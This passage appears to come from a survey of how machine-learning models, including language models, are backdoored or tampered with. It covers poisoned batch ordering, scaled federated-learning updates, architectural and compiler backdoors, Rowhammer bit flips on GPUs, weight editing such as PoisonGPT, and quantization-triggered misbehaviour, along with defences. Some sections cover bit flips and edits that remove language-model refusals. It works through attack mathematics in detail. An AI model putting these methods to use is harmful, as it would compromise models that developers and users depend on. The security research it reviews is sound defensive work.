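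To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to choose which examples appear and how often, as well as their order. The code calculates the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce, samples 300 batches of clean examples and submits the one whose gradient is closest. With a large flag-like pattern as the trigger, an attacker who could read the model's weights had a success rate of 91 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent for ordinary poisoning. Without access to the weights, the best average was 68 per cent, and results varied widely with the target label. A pattern of nine white lines worked on at most 34 per cent of images with access and 18 per cent without it, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

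The sorting attacks also need more than one pass through the data, because the attack code uses the first pass to record it. To attack a language model that trains on most of its text only once, the attacker would have to read the dataset in advance. A developer can prevent the attack by computing the order from a random seed chosen beforehand and checking that the batches arrive in that order. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers document where their randomness comes from.

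### Replacing an average

In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own devices and send a server only the changes to the weights. Google uses it to improve next-word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard without collecting what people type. Participants control their own training, so they can submit any numbers they like. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that exploit this as model poisoning, separately from data poisoning.

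Let G be the current model, n the total number of participants and m the number that the server selects for a round. Participant i sends back a model L_i, and the server computes

G_new = G + (η/n) Σ_i (L_i − G),

where η is now the server's learning rate. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) derived what an attacker must send to make G_new equal to a backdoored model X. Close to the end of training, the honest updates point in different directions and nearly cancel out. Leaving them out gives X = G + (η/n)(L_attacker − G), and therefore

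L_attacker = G + (n/η)(X − G).

The attacker trains X, subtracts the current model and multiplies the difference by n/η, which is 100 when n = 100 and η = 1. Suppose a weight is 2 and the attacker wants it to be 2.5. They send an update of 50, the server divides it by 100, and the weight moves by 0.5. If the other nine participants' updates in that round add up to 0.3, the result is 2.503. Without scaling, the attacker's update of 0.5 would have moved the weight by only 0.005.

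Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier using these same values, with ten participants per round. One malicious participant in one round was enough to make the model label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The attack success rate immediately rose to nearly 100 per cent, then declined gradually as honest training continued. In a next-word predictor with about 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones achieved an average success rate of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. The server selected 100 participants per round, so it picked one of the eight about once in 100 rounds, but a single selection could be enough for the attack to work.

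*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than a slower attack, in which malicious participants submit backdoored updates over many rounds. The large scaled update used in model replacement is conspicuous if the server can see it. But many systems protect participants' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates and therefore also hides the attacker.

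### Clipping and robust aggregation

Norm clipping limits the length of each update. If an update u is longer than a threshold τ, the server multiplies it by τ/‖u‖. With a threshold of 1 in the example above, the server shrinks the attacker's update from 50 to 1, so it moves the weight by 0.01. The attacker would need at least 50 such rounds to bring the weight to 2.5, even if honest participants did nothing to reverse the change.

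Attackers can adapt to a limit on update size by scaling their updates only up to that limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained the backdoored model with a penalty for looking unusual to the server's detector. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that attackers have evaded defences based on the norm, or length, of updates and on other statistics by keeping the length and variance of their updates within normal limits. Clipping still slows attackers down, because a smaller update changes the model less.

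Other defences replace the average itself. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted sum of updates can tolerate even one malicious participant, because of the same algebra that makes model replacement work. Their proposed rule, Krum, selects one update and discards the others. For each update, the server ignores the f + 1 furthest from it, where f is the number of malicious participants to be tolerated, and adds up the squared distances to the rest. It then adopts the update with the lowest total. Take the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 50, with f = 1. The totals for the first four are 0.10, 0.05, 0.13 and 0.34, and the total for 50 is over 4,700. Krum picks 1.0, while the average would have been 10.92. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) notes that the original rule requires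 f < (n − 2)/2, where n is the number of updates, so it can tolerate malicious participants only up to slightly less than half of the total.

Krum removes outliers, so an adaptive attacker sends updates that are not outliers. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes colluding participants who all send the same update, the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. Because the distance between their updates is zero, Krum may choose one of them and move the model slightly in the wrong direction. The median can also move the model in the wrong direction. If the honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the malicious ones are −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1. Both attacks require a large minority of malicious participants, and the attack on Krum assumes they know the honest updates.

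Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that assumptions like these have made federated learning look more vulnerable than it is. In earlier studies of attacks that lower overall accuracy, the attacker controlled 20 to 50 per cent of participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01 per cent a realistic upper limit for attackers who break into devices and manipulate updates directly, and 0.1 per cent for those who can only poison the data on them. Even 0.01 per cent of Gboard's installations would be 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 per device.

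With plain averaging and 0.01 per cent of participants manipulating updates, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, which seems too strong for the second result. With robust aggregation, 1 per cent of participants reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in most settings, and simple norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. The aggregation rule Krum itself lowers accuracy considerably, reaching only 46.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 86.6 per cent for averaging, because participants' data differ and Krum discards almost everyone's contribution. A variant that averages several selected updates reached 86.2 per cent.

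Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument covers attacks on overall accuracy, so it does not settle the question for backdoors. The next-word experiment had 8 malicious participants among 80,000, or 0.01 per cent, which is within the limit they call realistic. But that experiment used no clipping, and its models had at most 10 million weights. The scaling attack also applies when organisations pool their computers to train a large language model and simply average the updates, because the algebra does not depend on the model's size. How well clipping would work for such a model is an open question. Contracts and professional maintenance may protect a small group of organisations better than they could protect a billion phones, but each organisation would have more influence on the result than a single phone.

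### What a training record can verify

A reproducible build lets anyone compile a program from its source code and obtain the same file, byte for byte. A mismatch reveals tampering that happened after the source code was written. Comparing builds can't reveal a malicious loss function that reviewers overlooked in the source, because every correct build would include it. Training logs record settings, data and checkpoints, which helps investigators reconstruct a run, but an attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can falsify it.

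Proof-of-learning makes a log checkable by repeating parts of the training. In the scheme that *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) defines, whoever trains the model records intermediate weights, the examples used at each step, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the architecture, the optimiser and the loss. This suits a customer who pays a contractor to train a model. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the test, the verifier starts from the recorded weights θ_i, applies the training step g to the recorded examples x_i and checks that

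d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different graphics processors.

If a log passes, the recorded steps could have produced the recorded weights, but those steps may still have been harmful. If the verifier's copy of g contains the same malicious loss code as the contractor's, every step will match, so the verifier needs an independently reviewed copy. An attack on the data order will also pass unless the verifier checks the order against an agreed random seed. The contractor could also exploit the tolerance, because each check starts from the contractor's own recorded weights. At every step, the contractor could shift the weights by just under ε in the same direction. With ε = 0.01, a thousand such shifts could add up to nearly 10, although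 the genuine gradient updates would probably undo part of that.

Researchers also dispute how hard it is to forge a proof-of-learning log, as the title of *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) suggests. Proof-of-learning conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, because to repeat a participant's training, a verifier would need the private data that is supposed to stay on the participant's device.

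## Backdoors in the architecture and the compiled program

Every backdoor described so far ends up in the weights, so an owner who distrusts a model can retrain it from scratch on clean data. This fails if the backdoor is in the architecture, because the retrained model keeps the same architecture. It also fails if the compiler, the program that turns a model into machine code, adds a backdoor every time it runs.

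### A rule that training can't change

An architectural backdoor contains a detector, which computes a number d from the input. Ideally, d is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A path carries d to a later point in the network, where an extra step uses it to change the result. When d is 0, that step must do nothing, or the owner may notice a loss of accuracy.

Adding these parts to the one-weight model f = θx gives

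f(x; θ) = (1 − d)θx − 6d.

Without the trigger this is just θx, and training on the example in which 2 should give 6 moves θ to 3. With the trigger the output is −6 whatever θ is, because the −6 is a constant in the program. If y is the correct output, the gradient of the squared error is

∇L = 2(f − y)(1 − d)x,

which is zero whenever d is 1. Suppose the owner has discovered the trigger and trains on a corrective example, in which the input 2 with the trigger should give 6. The loss is (−6 − 6)² = 144, but θ does not move. In the poisoned model with two weights, where the backdoor was a weight of −12, the same example would push that weight back towards zero.

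A real detector has to compute its output d from pixels or tokens using only fixed operations. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built one that detects a checkerboard of three by three pixels. It measures how much white and how much black each small block of the image contains, amplifies both measurements and multiplies them. The product is large only if the block contains both colors. A sharp edge between pure black and pure white would also give a large product, so the detector is not exact. An extra connection carries the result past the early layers and adds it to the data entering the final layers. This connection has to start at the original image because the attacker cannot know what the early layers' outputs will mean after someone else trains those layers.

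Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this backdoor with two stored in weights, one created with poisoned data and the other by editing a trained network's weights directly. The first column of figures below shows the best of 50 models' percentage accuracy on ordinary images, then on images with the trigger. The other columns show the results after the owner continued training on a different set of traffic signs, or reset all the weights and trained on photographs of celebrities.

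| Backdoor | Model used as supplied | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 81.2 → 10.1 | Fades slowly | No effect |
| Edited weights | 77.0 → 19.6 | Gone after one epoch | No effect |
| Architecture | 80.2 → 10.0 | Remains | Accuracy falls about eightfold, to chance |

The architectural backdoor slightly lowered accuracy on clean images, and the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave. One retrained network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith, but nobody could have predicted that from the architecture. The backdoor's detector also must not react to ordinary images during training. In some early designs it did, and the network learned to compute the same signal and subtract it.

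### Twelve designs and two tests of reviewers

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits. They built detectors that can recognise any pattern the attacker chooses, using logic gates made from operations that neural networks already contain. A search through combinations of four such operations found 1,067 exact ways to make one type of gate, so a platform could not realistically list and block them all. Because these detectors can be exact, d stays at 0 throughout clean training. Networks trained from the same random seed with and without the backdoor had bit-for-bit identical weights. An attacker can also add the backdoor to a trained model without changing its weights.

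Langford and colleagues classify backdoor designs by three choices. The trigger detector may use stored constants or only operations. Its signal may travel on a separate path, through the network's ordinary data, or partly on each. The result may be an answer the attacker chose or just a wrong one. These choices give 12 classes, and an example of each worked on every triggered image with no loss of accuracy on other images. Ten of the twelve needed 6 to 22 extra lines of code. Eleven made the model 3.5 to 8 per cent slower. The other, which sent a chosen answer through the network's ordinary data, made it more than 100 times slower.

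To see whether developers would notice the backdoors, Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, five of them undergraduates. Participants first compared pairs of architectures and preferred the backdoored one a third of the time. This is weak evidence about backdoors, since each pair contained two different networks and people mostly chose by familiarity and coding style. They then had two minutes to inspect each model, knowing that it might contain a backdoor. They found it in 11 of 30 cases (37 per cent), according to the results for individual models, though the paper's text has 10. They also suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 clean models. The researchers call the study anecdotal, and a proper security review would take longer than two minutes.

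A later study, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), made a fairer comparison by showing 14 participants clean and backdoored versions of two models. Eight preferred the backdoored version of the first model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the second. After a warning, one participant found the first backdoor and nobody found the second. Both studies are small, but they suggest that reading the code is a weak defence.

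Langford and colleagues suggest that reviewers check only the parts of the network where a trigger detector could work. An attacker who doesn't know the final weights can interpret only the raw input, the final output and any layers that the owner leaves frozen, so a reviewer can trace where those values go and ignore most of the network. Another defence puts small trainable layers before and after the model. The layer before the model distorts the input in a way the attacker cannot predict, so the detector may no longer recognise the trigger. In the team's tests, this defence disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

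### Other users' data in the same batch

The backdoors above change the answer to the attacker's own input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reaches other users' requests. A server usually stacks several users' requests in one array, called a batch, and runs the model on the whole batch at once to make full use of its processors. Normally each row of the array goes through the same calculations without affecting the others, and the server returns each row of output to the right user. But only the model's own operations keep the rows separate, and a model can validly include an operation that copies row 2 into row 1.

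Küchler and colleagues added such operations to language models, activated by a trigger at the start of the attacker's prompt. One version copies another user's output into the attacker's row, and another replaces the victim's output with the attacker's. The design guarantees that both work whenever the trigger is present. Together they added 19 operations to the more than 4,000 in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and 8 kilobytes to its 5.7-gigabyte file.

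A third version shifts the victim's data inside the network in a direction that changes the model's behaviour, such as by making it repeat the user's prompt in its answer. When the shift was applied at the best layer, three models with 2 to 8 billion weights repeated the prompt in at least 88 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 8 per cent normally. Choosing the wrong layer could make the attack useless, but an attacker can test every layer beforehand. The attacker can't choose whose requests share the batch, so these attacks are better suited to eavesdropping on strangers than to targeting a particular person.

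### Proving that rows stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that can rule out this leakage before anyone deploys the model. It works on the model's computational graph. The program gives each user in the batch a number and attaches a pair of labels to every value in the graph: the lowest and the highest number of any user whose data could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as

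(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)).

A value that depends only on user 2 has the labels (2, 2). Adding a value from user 3 gives (2, 3), and the unequal numbers show that the two users' data have mixed. Weights have the labels (+∞, −∞), which leave any other pair unchanged. Because the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise, no later operation can hide the mixing. If every value in user 2's output has the labels (2, 2) or those of a constant, no other user's data affected the output. The program does not need the trigger as an input, because it follows every route through the graph, including those that only a trigger would open.

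The team ran the program on 1,680 public model files in ONNX, a common format for such graphs. It proved 361 safe and found leakage in 269, all of it apparently accidental. The cause was an operation that quantizes values while the model runs. It takes the smallest and largest values in the whole batch and divides the range between them into 255 steps. If one user's values run from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008. If another user's request contains a 10, the steps grow to 0.043 and the first user's values are rounded more coarsely. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit.

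The other 1,050 files received neither verdict. The program needs fixed array sizes, an identifiable batch dimension and a rule for every operation, and each proof covers only the input sizes it checked. It proves only that one user's output doesn't depend on another user's input. A backdoor that makes a vision model misread the attacker's own stop sign would therefore pass. The program also doesn't check for timing or hardware leaks.

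### A compiler that adds the backdoor

The proof assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modifies TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it inserts a trigger detector and an alternative output into each model it compiles. An owner could inspect the data, training code, architecture and weights and find nothing, because the backdoor does not exist until compilation. Retraining does not help, because the owner would compile the new model with the same tool.

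Testing the finished program is unlikely to find the backdoor, because the trigger is too rare to turn up by chance. The text trigger was the spacing between seven uses of the word "and", with gaps of up to nine tokens. That allows 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) patterns, and the chosen one did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The image trigger was a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour values each, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns. In the tests, the attack worked on every input containing the trigger and did not affect inputs without it.

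Clifford and colleagues then examined a compiled language model with a tool that partly reconstructs source code from machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. They conclude that someone who knows the exact attack could find the backdoor, but that detection is impractical in general. One possible defence is to run the model twice, adding slight random noise to the input the second time, and compare the answers. This doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger could still work despite the noise. Auditing the compiler's source code would help if the attacker had contributed a malicious component to an open project, but not if the user had downloaded a compiled model or a ready-made compiler.

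### Rounding differences in honest compilers

An attacker may not need to change the compiler. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can change the final result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers merge and reorder steps to make models faster. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in three compilers. They found tiny differences in every case, but none changed a label in samples of 100 ordinary inputs.

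They then designed models that amplify these differences. Suppose a triggered input produces 0.4999999 at some point in the original model and 0.5000001 in the compiled one, while clean inputs produce much smaller values. A layer that subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative numbers with zero will output 0 before compilation and 0.0000001 afterwards. The attacker trains the later layers to turn that small signal into the chosen label. The original model therefore behaves correctly even when the trigger is present, so someone who runs it or scans it for backdoors sees nothing wrong.

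Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six models and report that the trigger had no effect before compilation and a 100 per cent success rate after it. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the uncompiled models. The attack also worked on compilers and processors other than the ones the attacker had prepared for. An owner could scan the compiled program, but compilation usually strips out the functions that compute gradients, which some detectors need.

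The team also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. The search started from inputs for which the model's two highest logits were almost equal, so even a rounding difference could change the answer. These triggers are much weaker than one that works on any input. The result is better evidence that compilation can change close decisions than that popular models are open to attack.

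### Getting the design or tool adopted

None of these works reports an attacker using an architectural or compiler backdoor outside an experiment. Langford and colleagues mention a malicious dependency that reached test versions of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework, in late 2022. That incident shows that attackers can get into the tools developers use, but it did not involve a backdoor in a model's architecture.

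To use one of these attacks, someone has to get the victim to adopt a particular design, model file or compiler. Most developers choose from a few standard architectures, and if they load them from a well-maintained library, an attacker has to get a malicious change past its maintainers. Backdoors are easier to spread through unofficial copies. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that public versions of even well-known networks differ in small ways, so an unfamiliar line of code need not look suspicious. Küchler and colleagues see a greater risk from third parties who convert models to other formats or share fine-tuned versions than from rogue employees at leading laboratories, where other staff review code.

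An attacker who can run arbitrary code on the victim's computer, for instance through an unsafe model file, often has simpler options than any of these. Architectural backdoors are most useful against a careful victim who isolates the model or accepts only a graph of permitted operations, because they consist of permitted operations. Such a victim could use a program to compare the graph with one built from the official source code. If the two versions otherwise match, the program can easily list 19 extra operations among 4,000, which are hard to spot by eye.

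## Altering stored weights

An attacker can change a model's weights without touching its architecture or compiler. A finished model's weights are stored in a file and, while the model runs, in a computer's memory. An attacker who can write to the file can edit the weights directly. Without that access, an attacker may still be able to disturb the memory chips, or publish a model that behaves well until a user compresses its weights.

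### What one flipped bit does

Many language models store each weight in bfloat16, a format with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128),

where e and m are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. For the weight 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. It then swamps every sum it enters. Flipping the last exponent bit instead makes e 127 and the weight 1. Flipping the last fraction bit changes it only to about 0.504.

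The damage from flipping a bit depends on the number format as well as which bit is flipped. FP16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, so changing the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536. In an eight-bit integer, flipping the top bit shifts the value by 128 steps out of 256, so no single flip can produce an extremely large value, and an attacker has to choose bits more carefully.

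*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), by Rakin and colleagues, introduced progressive bit search, a method for choosing which bits to flip. A flip that changes a weight by Δw changes the loss by roughly g × Δw, where g is the gradient for that weight. If g is 0.5 and the flip adds 1.28 to the weight, the loss should rise by about 0.64. The method flips the most damaging bit it finds, then searches again with that change in place, because each flip alters the effect of the next. According to *TFL* (2026), a later study of language models, early work of this kind found that flipping a few well-chosen bits could greatly reduce accuracy.

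### Flipping bits without write access

Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory that the attacker has no permission to write. The main memory of a computer or graphics card stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If the attacker reads the row enough times before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby changes its value.

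The attacker has to run a program on the machine that holds the model. The program first hammers its own memory to find weak cells. Just before the model requests memory, the program releases a block containing a weak cell, so that some of the model's weights are stored there. It then hammers the adjacent rows, which it still holds. The program never writes to the model's memory, so ordinary access controls don't block the attack.

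In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues planted a backdoor this way on real hardware. Earlier work had only simulated the bit flips in software. They changed 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a small image classifier. The trigger then worked 92 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 89 per cent.

Most large models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, whose memory is harder to attack because it responds more slowly than ordinary memory, which leaves fewer reads per refresh, and because Nvidia does not disclose how addresses map to rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used tiny delays to work out the mapping and ran many reads in parallel. They attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The memory had a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily read rows, but it could track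 only 16 rows in each bank, a subdivision of a memory chip, so hammering 17 or more rows in turn got past it. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 reads of a single row between refreshes.

Lin and colleagues found only eight bits that would flip across four memory banks. They used four of these on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Two hit the top exponent bit, and either one cut average accuracy from 71.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The other two hit fraction bits and made almost no difference. These figures are the worst results from 50 placements of each model in memory, though eight placements were usually enough. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and the same method produced no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100 data-centre card.

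### Backdoors from a single bit

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to plant a usable backdoor by flipping one bit, which attracts less attention than making a classifier get everything wrong. The attack avoids the top exponent bit, because flipping it would break the model. It targets final-layer weights whose exponent has only one other zero, such as 01111110. Flipping that zero can turn a weight of 0.75 into 1.5. Most weights in these models lie between −1 and 1, so 1.5 is unusually large, but not large enough to disturb ordinary answers.

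They then compute a trigger for that weight. Gradient descent finds a faint image pattern that raises the input to the weight from, say, 0.1 to 10. Multiplied by the weight, this gives 15, which is added directly to the logit of the class the attacker wants. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the pattern alone worked on 14 per cent of images, the flip alone on 10 per cent, which is chance, and the two together on 99.96 per cent. Across four datasets, the two together worked on an average of 99.6 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.06 percentage points.

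The attacker needs a copy of the weights and some clean images, 1,024 in these tests. Li and colleagues ran the classifiers on two desktop computers with ordinary DDR3 and DDR4 memory, where weak cells are much more common than in the GPU experiment, and found 22,918 of them. Training the model for five more epochs changed the weights and reduced the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 13 per cent. But an attacker who tried neighbouring exponent bits could still find a combination of bit and trigger that worked about 99 per cent of the time. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on quantized models.

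Figures like these may overstate how well the attacks work. Hammering a row flips every weak cell in it that the pattern can reach, including ones the attacker didn't target, and *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that earlier designs ignore these extra flips. A single extra flip in a weight's exponent can ruin both the model and the backdoor. Weak cells also differ from chip to chip, so a result on one machine is little guide to results on another. *ROBBIN* concludes that published success rates typically reflect one lucky outcome on one device.

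An attacker has far more bits to search in a language model, but language models are vulnerable too. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) report in *PrisonBreak* that flipping between 5 and 25 bits removed most refusals from ten open models, and they carried out the attack against five of them on an A6000 GPU. *TFL* describes SilentStriker, an attack that makes a language model's answers wrong but keeps the text fluent, so a user would be slower to notice than if the model produced gibberish.

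### From one weight to the whole card

An attacker who can flip only a few weak memory cells needs one of them to hold part of a useful weight. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by targeting the GPU's page tables, which record what physical memory each program may use. The attack flips a bit in an entry belonging to the attacker's own program so that the entry points to another part of the table. The program can then rewrite the table and give itself access to everything in the GPU's memory, including other users' models.

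With that access, the attacker can set any weight to any value. Lin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can ruin a model's accuracy without changing its weights. They altered one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that does much of the arithmetic for neural networks, and accuracy fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Checking the weights would not have revealed the change. The same access let the team read out a language model's weights, so an attacker could also steal them.

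Both GPU attacks required error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair errors. On the A6000, it adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Nvidia had recommended ECC as the main protection against Rowhammer.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated error-correcting code (ECC) by producing many more bit flips. Earlier attacks read the rows next to the target no more often than the decoy rows that distract the built-in defence, but this attack reads the neighbouring rows more often. On four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off, it flipped between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for the first GPU attack. At that density, some 16-byte blocks contain two or three weak bits. ECC can misidentify three flips as a single error in a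 different bit, so it changes that correct bit and reports a successful repair.

With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card could detect but not repair, and one that corrupted data without being reported. Each detected error shuts down every program on the card until someone resets it, and the attacker could cause about one an hour. The corrupted data stay readable for about 10 milliseconds before the shutdown. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to corrupt page tables and take control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The attack using detected errors worked only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the main memory a device can reach, was off, while the one using the silent error worked even with it on.

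Silent errors are so rare that an attacker could hardly aim one at a chosen weight, but the page-table route needs only one such error. The researchers could test the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other three cards did not let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless describes the takeover as working on all four cards with ECC enabled. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November 2026.

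In the researchers' tests, the attack caused no bit flips on newer GDDR6 cards or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use. Operators who serve models from workstation cards, or rent out shares of them, therefore have the most reason to worry. A better hammering pattern may also cause flips on data-centre cards, as it did on the A6000, but nobody has demonstrated one yet.

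### What protection costs

On the A6000, ECC uses about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent in the GPUHammer tests. Some cloud companies leave it off by default. ECC stops the weaker attacks and turns most successful attempts at the strongest into crashes, which someone will notice. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, relayed Nvidia's revised advice to use ECC together with the IOMMU and not to treat it as a complete defence.

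Stronger error-correcting codes can repair more flips but use more memory and bandwidth. Nobody has measured the overhead on these cards of either stronger codes or hardware that counts the reads of every row. Administrators can monitor the number of corrected errors, which jumps during hammering. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it counts wrong repairs as successful ones.

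Another protection is to isolate users from one another. Nvidia can divide some GPUs so that different users' data never share a memory bank, or assign whole cards to one customer. This blocks tampering between tenants, but it gives up the savings from sharing and doesn't help if the owner runs an untrusted program on the same card. A driver that placed data at different physical addresses on each run would force the attacker to search for weak cells again every time, but it might reduce speed somewhat.

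Software can detect altered weights by computing their hash and comparing it with a stored one. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites schemes that do this, such as HASHTAG, and others that store the weights in a protective code. A simple language model reads all its weights once to produce each token, and a full check reads them all again, so checking at every token would roughly double the memory traffic. Checking once every hundred tokens would add about 1 per cent, but an attacker who flips a bit just after a check could have up to a hundred tokens before the next. An attacker who controls the page tables could also alter the stored hash or the program that compares it.

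Redundancy is the most expensive option. An operator can run the same model on two separate cards and compare the answers, which doubles the hardware bill. With three cards, a majority vote can also identify which one is wrong. If a backdoor passes every ordinary test, the comparison would still expose it the first time someone used the trigger, unless the attacker had planted it on both cards or in the weights file that both loaded.

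### Editing one fact

An attacker who can write to the model file can change the weights without exploiting weak memory cells. RAND rates this manipulation as moderately difficult. It has become easier as public collections of models have grown, because downloaders often can't verify where a model came from. Anyone who has open weights can also remove the model's safeguards through further training.

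A targeted edit needs much less computing than training. One layer of a language model turns an input vector k into an output Wk, where W is a table of weights. Suppose k is the vector that reaches the layer when the text mentions the first person on the Moon, and v is an output that would lead the later layers to give a false name. The editor replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk),

where u is a vector of the editor's choice and uᵀk is its dot product with k. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other input j, the output changes in proportion to uᵀj, so inputs at right angles to u see no change.

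Take a layer with two weights, 2 and 3, whose output for the input (a, b) is 2a + 3b. The editor wants the input (1, 0) to give 5 instead of 2, and chooses u = (1, 0). The weights become 5 and 3. The input (0, 1) still gives 3, while (0.1, 1), which slightly resembles the target, goes from 3.2 to 3.5. In a real layer with thousands of dimensions, an editor can choose u to be almost at right angles to most of the vectors that ordinary text produces. An unusual phrasing of the targeted question may produce a vector different enough that the edit has little effect on it.

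Benchmarks don't catch such a change because very few of their questions depend on the edited fact. If two questions in a test of 10,000 do, the score can fall by at most 0.02 percentage points. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It used ROME, a published method based on this type of update, to make the open model GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The model's answers on other subjects remained normal. A signature on the file would expose such a swap only to users who checked it against the real developer's key.

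BadEdit (2024) applied the idea to backdoors. The vector k stands for the trigger instead of a fact, and the edit connects it to the output the attacker wants. This needs only a small set of examples, while poisoning usually requires hundreds or thousands, and it leaves most of the model unchanged. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) used model editing to make a trigger switch off a model's refusals.

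### Weights that change when the user compresses them

An edited file contains the bad behaviour from the start, so a user who tests the right input will see it. Quantization allows an attacker to publish a file that doesn't. In its simplest form, quantization divides a weight w by a step size s and rounds:

q = round(w/s), and the stored value is s × q.

Quantization with a step of 0.1 rounds both 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.3. Each quantized value therefore corresponds to an interval of original weights, and an attacker can choose any point in it. Small changes to individual weights can add up. If a thousand weights feed one sum with inputs of 1, moving each weight by just under 0.05 can change the sum by almost 50 without altering any quantized value.

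Egashira and colleagues turned this into an attack on language models in 2024. They first train a model to misbehave and quantize it, noting the range of values that would quantize to the same result for each weight. They then train the full-precision version to behave well again, and whenever an update pushes a weight out of its range, they move it back to the edge. The largest weight in a block often sets the step size, so the attacker must leave it unchanged. The published model passes its tests, but anyone who quantizes it, even with a tool that hasn't been tampered with, gets the misbehaving one. The compiler attacks based on rounding differences are similar, but they need a trigger, whereas here quantization alone can change how the model responds to everyone.

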